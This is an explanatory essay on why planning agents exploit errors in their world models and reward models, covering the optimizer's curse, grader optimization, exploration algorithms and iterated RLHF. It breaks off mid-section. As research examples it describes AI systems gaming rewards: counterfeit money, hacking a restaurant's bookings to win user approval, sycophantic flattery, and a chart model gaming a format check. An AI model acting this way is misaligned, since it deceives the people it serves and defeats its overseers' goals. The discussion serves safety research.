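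The earlier formula for the overestimate used the intended reward R to score belief errors. Scoring them with the agent's own reward R̂ gives an equally exact split:

⟨R̂, F_T̂^π⟩ − ⟨R, F_T^π⟩ = ⟨R̂, F_T̂^π − F_T^π⟩ + ⟨R̂ − R, F_T^π⟩

The first term on the right is how far the plan's result falls short of what the agent predicted, measured by its own objective, R̂. The second is how much R̂ overstates the value of what really happens. The two terms are 0.81 and 0 for the wall, and 0 and 0.81 for the picture. An agent that maximizes R̂ does better by that objective if it reduces the first term, but gains nothing from reducing the second.

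An example about money from a debate among AI alignment researchers shows the same division. Suppose an agent is meant to earn a million dollars, and its reward model scores counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. The agent could tamper with its own memory so that it later believes it is rich. If it scores predicted futures with its present reward model, it will reject this plan, because its world model correctly predicts a future without the money. It could also print a million dollars in counterfeit notes. Its world model predicts this outcome correctly too, but its reward model scores it highly, so the agent has no reason to reject the plan even though its designers will be unhappy with the result.

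### Diamonds and "liemonds"

The debate was about whether an AI system's objective must be *adversarially robust*, meaning that it scores inputs sensibly even when an opponent has chosen them to fool it. A public chatbot clearly needs this, because some users try to break it. The need is less obvious for an agent working alone, and the researcher who opened the debate doubted that such an agent contains any opponent.

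One side answered that the planner itself is the opponent. They gave the example of an agent whose search combines three networks, which propose actions, predict the results and score them. If some unusual outcomes get very high scores by mistake, the search will tend to find them, even though no part of the agent is hostile to its designers. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, similarly argues that a planner using imperfect learned models in effect becomes an adversary of the reward model, pushing it into unfamiliar regions where it wrongly predicts high reward.

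The other side replied that intelligent agents plan by building on methods that have worked before and choosing what to think about next, not by searching for whatever their evaluator scores highest. An agent that has learned to pursue diamonds has good reason to study geology, but no obvious reason to look for flaws in its own concept of a diamond, since doing so never helped it get diamonds during training.

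To test this reply, the debaters imagined "liemonds", fake diamonds that the agent's objective counts as real. Liemonds are much easier to make, so an agent could score far higher by making them than by making as many real diamonds as it could. Suppose the agent considers simulating other superintelligent systems, researching diamonds, and researching liemonds. A reflective agent might reject the simulations because the simulated systems could manipulate it. But if its objective counts liemonds as diamonds, the same careful reasoning would lead it to choose liemonds over real diamonds.

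Defenders of the reflective agent answered that it would have to think of liemonds before it could pursue them. During training, it learned to look for diamonds by asking how they form or where people sell them, and the answers to those questions lead to diamonds. Each success would strengthen the habits that led to it. Nobody makes liemonds by accident while trying to make diamonds, so the agent would have to aim for them.

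Their opponents thought this view underestimated capable agents. An agent that can think of earning money by opening a restaurant or a printing shop can also think of printing counterfeit money, even if it has never seen any. People extend their values in similar ways. Someone who cares about saving lives may decide to freeze people's heads so that computers can one day run their minds, even though that concern developed only from lives lived in ordinary bodies.

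Much of the disagreement depends on which part of the agent contains the error. The debaters mostly called the scoring network a "value function", but a value function forecasts reward. If the forecast overrates liemonds and the agent's reward model gives them no reward, making liemonds will bring less reward than forecast, so the agent has reason to distrust the forecast. If the reward model itself rewards liemonds, there is no such shortfall. The argument for reflection is therefore good when the error is in the forecast but weak when it is in the reward model, unless the agent has some other reason to doubt that model.

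### Caring about diamonds or about evaluations

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that the liemond problem comes partly from a bad agent design, which he calls *grader optimization*. In this design, one part of the agent, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, evaluates them. The actor's only aim is to find the plan that gets the highest evaluation. Even if the designers built the grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce, the actor pursues high estimates rather than diamonds themselves.

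Turner illustrates the distinction with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work, so he would welcome a trick that made her give him top marks for doing nothing. In the other version, he cares about working hard, and the same trick would defeat his purpose. An agent of the second kind can still evaluate its options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer in Turner's sense, because he wants an enjoyable day and uses the evaluation only to choose one. A practical test is whether the agent would carry out a plan that it knows its evaluator overrates.

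Another participant in these discussions made the distinction more exact by splitting the grader into an outcome predictor, which predicts what a plan will lead to, and an outcome scorer, which rates how good that would be. These correspond to a world model and a reward model. An agent that wants the scorer to rate its plan's actual outcome highly would try to avoid errors in the predictor, but it would treat the scorer as correct by definition. If an agent wants only a high evaluation of the plan, it has no reason to avoid errors in either part. It would choose the 3-step route even if it knew that the wall was solid, because it wants only the evaluation of 0.81.

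| What the agent pursues | Known error in the predictor | Known error in the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A high evaluation of its plan | Exploits it | Exploits it |
| A real outcome that the scorer rates highly | Avoids it | Does not count it as an error |
| Diamonds, with the scorer as a fallible guide to them | Avoids it | Avoids it |

Turner has a strong case against the agent in the first row. But an agent that "cares about diamonds" could belong in either of the other two rows, and agents in those rows treat liemonds differently. To belong in the third row, the agent must treat "diamond" as something it could be wrong about, for example by consulting a geologist when its own concept is unclear.

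Turner's critics also doubt that giving an agent the right value is easier than building a good grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, but he thinks an imperfect value can still work. For example, someone who prefers pink diamonds and someone who prefers white ones would both produce diamonds. One supporter of Turner's position adds that grader optimization requires designers to get two things right, a grader that cannot be fooled and an actor that pursues its evaluations, while the alternative requires only an actor with the right value.

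The critics reply that the size of the errors matters more than the number of places where they can occur. Training could easily produce a son who values difficult tasks instead of hard work and keeps enrolling in harder courses while his grades get worse. If designers mistakenly reward an agent for holding a picture of diamonds up to a camera, the agent may learn to value pictures of diamonds. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might fill the world with clear quartz. In each case, the agent holds its value directly and has no grader to deceive, but the designers still don't get what they wanted.

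Even if an agent values something directly, searching for better plans still puts pressure on its concept of that thing. Suppose an agent that values diamonds finds a way to manufacture them with less energy but slightly more impurities. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is large, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency has led it to a borderline case, even though it wasn't looking for a flaw in its concept of a diamond.

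Turner accepts that agents with direct values can make bad mistakes. One reader of his essays imagined the son learning a little neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him work harder, and asking a friend to operate. The son would die because of an error in his beliefs that he never wanted to exploit. Turner claims that such an agent will encounter fewer of these errors because it doesn't seek them out. Critics point out that people usually consider only a few plans at a time, yet still join cults and invent harmful ideologies. Turner attributes many of these cases to other people who spread ideas by manipulation. The critics answer that people also arrive at such ideas sincerely, and that an AI that does as much thinking as a whole society would have as many chances to do so.

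An agent can also exploit errors without seeking them, because the optimizer's curse doesn't depend on the agent's motives. An agent that reflects on this effect can correct for it.

### How far to discount a promising plan

Smith and Winkler also proposed a correction for the optimizer's curse. The agent should treat each estimate as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with what it knows about plans in general. Suppose that true returns vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and that both are normal. The best guess at a plan's true return is then its estimate multiplied by

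1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. The highest of 100 estimates will be about 5.6, and shrinkage reduces it to 1.1, which is what the chosen plan returns on average.

This correction doesn't change which plan the agent picks, however, because dividing every estimate by five leaves them in the same order. It only lowers what the agent expects from the plan, which still helps if the agent can decline to act. If a plan must be worth more than 2 to justify carrying it out, the agent would act on the uncorrected estimate but not on the corrected one.

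Shrinkage changes the ranking only when the agent trusts some estimates more than others. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 2 with an error spread of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 5 with an error spread of 2. The familiar plan's estimate shrinks to 2/(1 + 0.25), or 1.6, and the unfamiliar plan's shrinks to 5/(1 + 4), or 1.0, so the agent now chooses the familiar plan. This makes precise the claim that a reflective agent avoids plans whose value it is likely to overestimate.

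The correction is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of its own errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has an error spread of 10, but the agent believes that every plan has an error spread of 2. If it searches a million plans, about 1,000 of them have the larger spread, and the highest estimate among these averages about 32.6. The agent divides this by 5 and expects a return of 6.5. It should have divided by 101, because the plan returns only about 0.3 on average. The best of the ordinary plans would have returned about 2.2. Although the agent corrected every estimate, its search still selected a plan whose error spread it had underestimated.

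These calculations apply to both kinds of error only if the agent counts both as errors. If the true returns still have a standard deviation of 1 and the belief errors 2, adding independent objective errors with a standard deviation of 1 gives the estimates a variance of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The designers would want the agent to multiply each estimate by 1/6. But an agent that treats its reward model as correct counts the objective error as part of a plan's true value, so it multiplies by 2/6.

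With 100 plans, the winning plan's estimate is about 6.1. The agent expects 2.0 from it and gets 2.0 on average by its own objective, but the plan is worth only 1.0 by the designers' objective. The agent's forecast is now perfectly calibrated, and the agent could not tell from its own results that half of the return comes from objective errors.

### Treating the objective as uncertain

An agent can discount errors in its objective if it treats the reward model as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), develops this idea for rewards that a designer writes by hand. The designer chooses a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments he has in mind. The agent should therefore infer what he wants from his choice of reward for those environments, and should not assume the reward is right elsewhere.

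In their model, the probability that a designer with true objective R writes down the reward R̃ is proportional to

exp(β · J_R(π_R̃))

Here π_R̃ is the behaviour that R̃ produces in the training environment, J_R is the return of that behaviour under the true objective, and β describes how reliably the designer picks a good reward. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer which objectives could have led the designer to choose R̃.

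The paper's example is a robot whose designer thinks about grass and dirt paths but forgets that the robot might encounter lava. The training environment contains no lava, so objectives that make lava harmless and objectives that make it disastrous fit the reward the designer wrote equally well. The agent therefore remains uncertain about lava and plans cautiously, choosing the route whose worst score across the plausible objectives is highest. In simulated grid worlds, these cautious agents mostly went around the lava, whereas agents that took the written reward literally tended to cross it.

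The same reasoning would help the robot in the picture example. If its training data contained no pictures of the goal, an objective that gives 1 for reaching a picture fits the data as well as one that gives 0. Let p be the probability that the picture counts. The expected return is then 0.81p for the 3-step plan and 0.53 for the 7-step plan, so the robot takes the longer route whenever p is below about 66%. The calculation for the wall is identical, with p as the probability that the wall has a gap. Once the agent has a probability for each kind of error, it can be equally careful about both.

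Designers have to add a distinction between what a reward model scores highly and what people want, because a model that outputs a single number has no built-in way to represent the possibility that the number is wrong. An agent built to predict the next state already represents that possibility for its predictions.

Some defenders of the reflective agent seem to assume this distinction. In one example, an agent uses its own evaluator to score the plan of searching as widely as possible for a high score. The evaluator predicts that this search would find plans that score well but are actually bad, so it gives the search a low score. But to count those plans as bad, the evaluator must already treat its scores as approximations to some better standard. A critic of this proposal objected that he could not say what that standard is, even for himself.

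Uncertainty about the objective also has drawbacks. An agent that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will avoid harmless new terrain along with the lava. And an uncertain agent still maximizes something, such as its average score over the objectives it considers plausible. If it wrongly assigns a 90% chance that the picture counts, it will walk to the picture. A wide search can find mistakes in these probabilities, just as it found the misjudged error spreads in the million-plan example.

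### What a search does without reflection

A simple search procedure takes none of these steps. It returns the plan with the best score without separately estimating how reliable that score is or checking whether its way of generating plans tends to produce overrated ones.

Most of the planners in the experiments above work roughly like this. The one that Spieler and Behnke tested follows the gradient of the predicted return, and following a model's gradient is also a standard way to construct images that fool a classifier. When such planners discount doubtful plans, it is because engineers added an uncertainty penalty to the score.

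Other agents choose at random but favour high scores. In one design from the diamonds debate, the agent picks a possible future h with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where U(h) is the future's score and T is a small number. At T = 0.5, a future that scores 2 points higher is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to be picked. Both sides agreed that such an agent would need an adversarially robust objective.

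Limiting the plans an agent considers can protect it even if it cannot reflect. A defender of the reflective agent compared planning to choosing images with a face classifier. Searching all possible images for the highest score will probably produce meaningless noise that fools the classifier. He predicted that if one instead takes 10,000 images from a network trained to generate realistic faces and keeps the five highest-scoring, all five will show faces. The protection weakens as the search grows. If the generator produces one misleading image in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a sample of 10 million will almost certainly include one.

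Unlike the agent's own self-correction, this protection works for errors in both beliefs and objectives, because the agent doesn't need to know which model is wrong or by whose standard. But it depends on the proposals not coming from the faulty scores. In many agents, the network that proposes actions learns from the network that scores them. If the scorer slightly overrates blue diamonds, training will push the proposals towards blue ones. One participant suggested that such an agent may start painting its diamonds when it later finds a bucket of blue paint.

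## How acting in the world corrects a world model

An agent that never reflects on its own errors can still discover some of them by carrying out its plans. For example, the robot whose world model contains a route through a solid wall drives forward and is still in front of the wall, although the model predicted that it would reach the far side. The robot adds this transition to its data. Retraining on it makes the model assign more probability to staying in front of the wall and less to passing through, and the robot plans again with the new model.

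Suppose the model uses frequencies to estimate the probability that the robot will pass through, and its counts start at four passes and no collisions. After k collisions, the estimate is 4/(4+k). If every collision ends the trial, the 3-step route is worth 0.81 times this estimate, and the 7-step route is worth 0.53. After two collisions, the estimated value of the 3-step route is 0.54, still slightly higher than that of the 7-step route. After the third, it drops to 0.46, and the robot takes the 7-step route.

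The robot can learn from hitting the wall without being told that this was bad, because its observed position differs from the predicted one whatever it was trying to do. This makes the data easy to collect. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that gathered camera images and actions unattended and without reward information, in front of a bin whose tilted edges kept the objects from falling out. But comparing predicted and observed positions does not help the robot that drives to a painted picture of its goal, because that robot arrives exactly where its world model predicted.

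### Exploitation as a way of finding errors

An agent that exploits errors in its model gets less reward, but it also collects useful data, because it keeps going to places where the model is too optimistic. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, say this is why agents that collect their own data can correct themselves. The new data comes from regions where the model predicts high reward and may be unreliable, the regions that matter most to the current policy.

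In the setting of the optimizer's curse, acting corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates in place. For example, an agent may have 100 equally good plans whose predicted returns have independent normal errors, and one trial may reveal a plan's true return. The agent tries the plan with the highest estimate, gets less than predicted, and moves on to the plan with the next-highest estimate. It stops when every untried plan looks worse than the ones it has tried, which takes about 50 trials because about half of the errors were positive. By then no overestimates remain, but the untried plans are still underestimated by an average of 0.8 standard deviations of the error.

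Two algorithms use optimism about the unknown to explore deliberately. One is E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which Kearns and Singh introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), the source of the simulation lemma. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits, the state counts as *known*. The agent then builds a model of the known states and represents everything else by a single extra state. It uses this model to compute one policy that maximizes reward within the known states and another that maximizes the chance of reaching the extra state within T steps. The agent follows the first policy if that policy's return is close to the best achievable, and the second otherwise.

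At least one of the two policies is always worth following. Suppose the best policy overall collects α more reward on average than any policy can collect within the known states. The extra reward must come from runs that leave those states. If no run can return more than G, the best policy must leave them in at least a fraction α/G of its runs. With α = 1 and G = 10, the agent can therefore find a policy with at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown state.

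R-Max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, designed for games against an opponent, needs only one policy because the optimism is in the model itself. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) restates it for a single agent. The agent needs to know R_max, the largest possible reward, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds a fictitious state to its model. For every state and action, the model predicts a reward of R_max and a certain move to the fictitious state, where every action earns R_max again.
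2. It marks every state-action pair as unknown.
3. It computes the best T-step plan under this model and follows it for T steps, or until another pair becomes known.
4. After each action, it records the next state. The first time it tries a pair, it also replaces the imagined reward with the observed one.
5. Once a pair has K recorded outcomes, it marks the pair as known and replaces the imagined move with the observed frequencies.
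6. It plans again from step 3.

The fictitious reward can lead an agent to take long detours. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes a discounted version in which an unknown state-action pair starts with a value of R_max/(1−γ), which is 10 when R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9. An agent that could earn a reward of 0.5 at every step, worth 5 in total, would go six steps without reward to reach an untried action.

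An agent following an R-Max plan may meet an unknown state-action pair and learn from it. If it is very unlikely to meet one, its true return is close to the predicted return, because the model is accurate for the pairs it does meet. The predicted return is also roughly equal to or higher than that of the best real policy, because the model never underestimates unknown pairs, so the plan must be nearly optimal.

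With 10 states, 10-step plans, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof requires a threshold K of at least (4 × 10 × 10 / 0.1)³, or 64 billion visits to each state-action pair. R-Max loses the proof's guarantee when K is low enough to be practical.

### Good plans that look bad

An ordinary planner does not correct errors that make a plan look worse than it is. If the world model wrongly predicts that an open door is locked, the planner rejects the route through it, so the robot never goes there and never observes that the door is open. Suppose one of the 100 plans above were half a standard deviation better than the rest. The agent would never try it if its error was below −0.5 standard deviations, which happens 31% of the time.

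R-Max avoids this by starting with only optimistic errors, but a low sampling threshold can introduce pessimistic ones. If an action works 80% of the time and the agent stops sampling it after three attempts, there is a 0.8% chance that all three fail. If they do, the model predicts that the action never works, and the agent may never try it again. Uncertainty penalties deliberately introduce pessimistic errors.

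One remedy is to keep collecting data in places the planner would not choose. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with *data aggregation*. In each round, about half of the new transitions come from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights. The agent adds them to its earlier data, refits the model to all of it, and plans again.

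They compared this with training once on a fixed batch, where the bound on the loss depends on a mismatch ratio, the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 200. Planning tends to raise this ratio, because a model can badly underestimate costs where it has little data, and the planner then goes there. With aggregation, the bound depends instead on the same ratio for the policy that one hopes to match, which good exploration data keeps small.

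Ross and Bagnell tested aggregation on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in turbulent air, collecting 100 new transitions per round. An earlier method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration data. Aggregation performed well with every source of exploration data they tried, and eventually outperformed the expert controller.

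### How quickly new data closes the gap

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between agents that can collect new data and agents that cannot. They trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 simulated tasks, including locomotion, object manipulation and simple games. An "Active" agent collected its own data over a million steps. A "Passive" agent had all of that data from the start but could not add to it. A "Tandem" agent trained on the same batches in the same order as the Active agent, and differed from it only in its random starting parameters.

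Although the offline agents had learned from the same data, they did worse on many tasks, and their world models made larger errors along the paths they took. A world model that is accurate in the states one policy visits may be inaccurate in the states another visits. Even when the Tandem agent used an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step, its performance dropped on some tasks, substantially on a few.

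When the Passive agent collected 2,000 steps with its own policy for every 20,000 steps of training, or 10% self-generated data, its scores recovered to about the Active agent's level. A second version collected data only when the model's loss on new episodes exceeded 1.35 times its loss on stored ones. It needed 5.67% self-generated data on average, with 9.8% on a pick-and-place task and 0.5% on *Space Invaders*. These percentages seem to leave out the real episodes that the agent ran to check the loss, so the true amount of interaction was larger. Chen and colleagues mainly report scores and prediction losses, and a large prediction loss can come from details that don't affect the return.

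Guo, Lee and colleagues came closer to comparing predicted with true return on a physical robot. In *VLAW* (2026), they adapted a video world model to five kinds of task, such as scooping snacks into a bowl and erasing marks from a whiteboard. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real runs per kind of task, and the model learned from both the failures and the successes. They then took 50 clips of the robot handling objects, replayed the recorded actions in the model, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones.

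| Data used to adapt the world model | Predicted success | Actual success | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 78% | 60% | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own runs | 54% | 60% | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

The model had overestimated the success rate by 18 percentage points before the update and underestimated it by 6 afterward. Nearly all of the optimistic errors disappeared, while the pessimistic ones rose from two to four, a change too small to mean much. The clips replayed actions that the robot had already carried out, so the test does not show how accurate the updated model would be when a planner is searching for its remaining errors.

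The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points in total, and Guo and colleagues reported a benefit of 11.6% from training on generated video. Training the world model required only the recordings of the real runs. People also labeled each run as a success or a failure, and those labels were used to train the reward model and select examples for the policy.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *World-Gymnast*, updating the world model online made it match reality much better on a drawer-opening task. *Rollback* also corrects its world model with real transitions from the policy being trained. It reports success rates 11 to 12 percentage points above the strongest alternative on three robot tasks, though the gain comes from the whole method, not just the correction. But *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, which reproduced VLAW, found a decline that raised doubts about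 whether imagined runs reliably link actions to their results. It recommends screening those runs for consistency with the actions as well as for apparent success.

### When observation fails to correct the model

All of these corrections require new data from the places where the model is wrong. In a maze task from Chen and colleagues, a point must move between opposite corners. The Active agent reached the goal through cells with a median of 650 visits in the data. The Passive and Tandem agents failed, and the cells on their paths had medians of 54.5 and 37 visits. Once such an agent enters unfamiliar cells, the world model predicts badly and the policy chooses bad actions, which lead to more unfamiliar cells. Training only on expert data made the problem worse, because experts rarely visit the places a novice reaches by mistake.

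Acting can correct a world model too late to prevent serious harm. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe an agent whose first state has one good action, while every other action leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the agent can't learn which action is good except by trying the others. Similarly, a robot using R-Max at the top of a staircase would treat an untried step over the edge as a way to the maximum reward. The fall would correct its model, but the robot would be at the bottom with a broken axle. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore consider their results mainly relevant to environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. Kearns and Singh acknowledge a similar limit for discounted returns, since an agent cannot make up for its "youthful mistakes". In that case, E³ only guarantees a near-optimal policy from the state where the agent ends up, which may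 already be a bad one.

Both algorithms also assume that the agent can always identify its current state. Real robots must infer their state from sensors, as Ibarz and colleagues note, and some outcomes leave no trace in the readings. Suppose a robot packing wine glasses presses too hard. Its camera shows the same closed box whether or not a glass inside has cracked. The world model can therefore learn to predict the images perfectly while its implicit estimate of the glasses' condition stays wrong. A customer's complaint could correct that estimate, but only if someone links the complaint to the recording of that box.

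A sensor that no longer measures what it used to can strengthen a false belief. Suppose the robot in front of the wall works out its position by counting wheel turns, and a technician has fitted tyres that slip. The wheels spin against the wall, the counter advances, and the robot records a position on the far side, just as its world model predicted. Retraining on that record then raises the model's probability of passing through the wall. A camera would reveal the error, unless the robot had covered the lens or the camera's readings were wrong in the same way.

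Even plentiful, accurate data cannot fix a model that is unable to represent the true dynamics. In a second version of the hovering task, Ross and Bagnell delayed the effect of each command by one step. The helicopter's next movement then depended on the previous command, which was not part of the state that their linear model used, so no choice of parameters could make the model exact. Aggregation still produced a good policy. In general, it guarantees either a good policy or the discovery that no model of the chosen kind fits the collected data well, in which case engineers know to choose another kind. A limited model may also have to sacrifice accuracy in one region to fit another, so Ross and Bagnell keep exploration data at half of the total. If its share were small, the model could fit the places the current policy visits and still fit the exploration data poorly.

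#### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

A limited model can also fit everything the agent sees and still keep it from a better plan. Economists call such a situation a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after action a, and let Q_θ(·|a) be what the model predicts with parameters θ. If the agent always takes a, its learning settles on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth on that action:

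θ*(a) = the θ that minimizes KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

Action a is an equilibrium if it is also the best action according to Q_θ*(a). The action produces the data, the data supports the belief, and the belief recommends the action. (If several values of θ fit equally well, the agent may hold any mixture of them.)

Suppose a delivery robot can drive slowly and make one trip a minute, or drive twice as fast and make two. A trip counts as a delivery only if the load stays on. The load falls off on 20% of slow trips and 25% of fast ones, so the robot actually averages 0.80 deliveries a minute at the slow speed and 1.50 at the fast one. But its model can only represent a risk that grows with the square of the speed, so it always predicts that the load is four times as likely to fall off on a fast trip as on a slow one.

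| Source of the data | Estimated risk on slow trips | Predicted return, slow | Predicted return, fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trips only | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | Slow |
| Fast trips only | 6% | 0.94 | 1.50 | Fast |
| Half of each | 8% | 0.92 | 1.33 | Fast |

A robot that starts out driving slowly has a false model, yet it predicts its own results perfectly and keeps driving slowly, although it could make nearly twice as many deliveries by driving fast. A robot that starts out driving fast also has a false model, but it makes the right choice. Both are in equilibrium, so neither changes its speed. Collecting half of the data at each speed makes the slow robot switch to driving fast, even though its model still cannot represent both risks correctly.

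Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models and argue that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, can be such an equilibrium. In their account, the language model's representation of feedback cannot separate approval from accuracy, and its flattering answers produce data that appears to justify more flattery. They report that experiments on six model families reproduced the behaviour patterns their theory predicts.

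It is unclear how well the theorem applies to a trained language model, because it concerns an agent that updates explicit beliefs from the results of its own actions and then chooses the best action under those beliefs. The theorem also shows only that any behaviour the agent settles into must be one that such beliefs can justify. It does not show that every such behaviour will occur, so Xu and colleagues go further than the theorem when they call these failures "structural necessities". Experiments on behaviour alone can't establish that a false world model causes the failures. Xu and colleagues explain sycophancy partly by biased feedback, but if the feedback rewards agreement, a model with perfectly accurate beliefs about that feedback would flatter users too. The fault would then be in the objective, and more observations of the same feedback would not correct it.

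## What corrects an objective

The robot at the wall changed its plan after a few collisions, and nobody had to monitor it. The robot that drives to the painted picture of its goal gets the return its models predicted, 0.81, so repeating the drive would give it no reason to revise anything.

Correcting this reward model requires a person who sees a clip that ends at the picture and can tell the picture from the real goal. Suppose that person compares the clip with one that ends at the real goal, and prefers the real goal. Both endings have a reward of 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gave this choice a probability of 50%, and training on the label lowers the picture's reward relative to the goal's. If the goal's reward stays at 1, the robot switches to the 7-step route once the picture's reward drops below 0.66, because 0.81 × 0.66 is about 0.53, the value of the 7-step route. At that point,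 the reward model predicts a 59% chance that the person prefers the real goal, so a small change in the reward model is enough to change the robot's route.

### Forecasts, scores and questions

The picture's high rating could come from three places, and a different kind of evidence corrects each.

| Where the mistake is | How it looks in the example | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The forecast at the picture is high, but the reward model gives 0 there | Later rewards |
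| Reward model | The picture gets a reward of 1, but people reject it when asked | New human labels |
| Choice of what to ask or measure | People see only the robot's camera view, in which the picture looks like the goal, and approve | People's decision to ask or measure something else |

Errors in the value function shrink as the agent acts. If the forecast at the picture is 1, the reward there is 0, and each visit closes a tenth of the gap, the forecast falls to 0.59 after five visits and the robot takes the longer route. *ALOE* (2026) trains robots over several rounds and keeps updating the value function with new successes and failures. On a phone assembly task, the share of recorded frames in which a human operator was in control fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. The policy also changed, so this drop can't be attributed to the value function alone. People also had to define success and step in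 when the robot made mistakes.

New labels can correct a reward model only if the question raters answer brings out what they want. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a table at a restaurant that is full. The system hacks the restaurant's records and puts her name on someone else's booking. She sees that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs up. A reward model could predict her thumbs up perfectly, and more ratings of the same kind would only confirm that prediction. To correct the model, someone has to decide that users should also see how the system got the table.

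A language model may well be able to predict that people would object to the stolen booking. Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, says she once worried that a robot told to clean a room would not recognise that people cared about a house of cards in it. By 2024 this no longer worried her, because language models could answer questions about what people care about. She was concerned that developers had no reliable way to turn this knowledge into a training objective. She asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy. Its answer was no when it had to explain itself and yes when it had to reply in one word.

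### When a program supplies the reward

In programming and mathematics, developers often replace the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. The check needs no human labels during training, and how persuasive an answer sounds doesn't affect the result. The agent's predictions of whether it will pass are as easy to correct as its predictions about walls. But people still have to choose the check, and passing it doesn't show that they chose a good one.

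Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If a reward learned from people favours bad answers, they trace this to the people's preferences. If a test or proof checker favours bad answers, they call it a specification failure, because a correctly specified check would distinguish good answers from bad ones.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. Accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer itself into account. The format check worked as written, so running it more often would not have revealed the problem.

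### Relabelling what the optimized policy produces

Developers usually train a learned reward model on responses from the policy as it was before optimization. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this error can persist even with unlimited labels on the original responses if the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly. Training then finds the parameters that fit best on the original responses, and these generally differ from the ones that fit best on the optimized policy's responses.

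Suppose people rate an answer of x hundred words at x(4 − x) points, which peaks at 200 words, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. If all the labelled answers are about 100 words long, the line rises by about 2 points per hundred words, however many labels there are. A policy that follows it will write longer and longer answers. If the line matches people's rating at 100 words, it gives 9 points at 400 words, where people give 0. Labels on answers of about 300 words would have produced a line that falls by 2 points per hundred words.

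*Iterated RLHF* collects such labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several versions of it. The most robust one works like this:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A labeller picks the better response in each pair.
3. The new comparisons join those from all earlier rounds.
4. A new reward model learns from the whole pool.
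5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy against the new reward model, starting again from the original policy.

The loop then returns to step 1 with the new policy. It corrects the reward model in the same way that Ross and Bagnell's data aggregation corrects a world model, except that each new example requires a judgement as well as an observation.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or, in some cases, 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, labelled by a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of humans. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences for every way of combining the labels, as long as the policy had started afresh. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed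 from round to round, but most versions gained little after the third, and all still overoptimized slightly after the fourth. The distributions of proxy and gold rewards also still diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point, which the averages did not fully show.

Correcting the reward model did not always fix the policy. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The driving robot's planner would use a corrected reward immediately because it searches again every few steps, whereas a trained policy has to unlearn the behavior it learned from the old reward.

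The loop is also not guaranteed to converge. It would reach a stable point if retraining the reward model on the responses it led to left the model unchanged. One proof of fast convergence to such a point requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses, but Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

#### Cheaper substitutes for new labels

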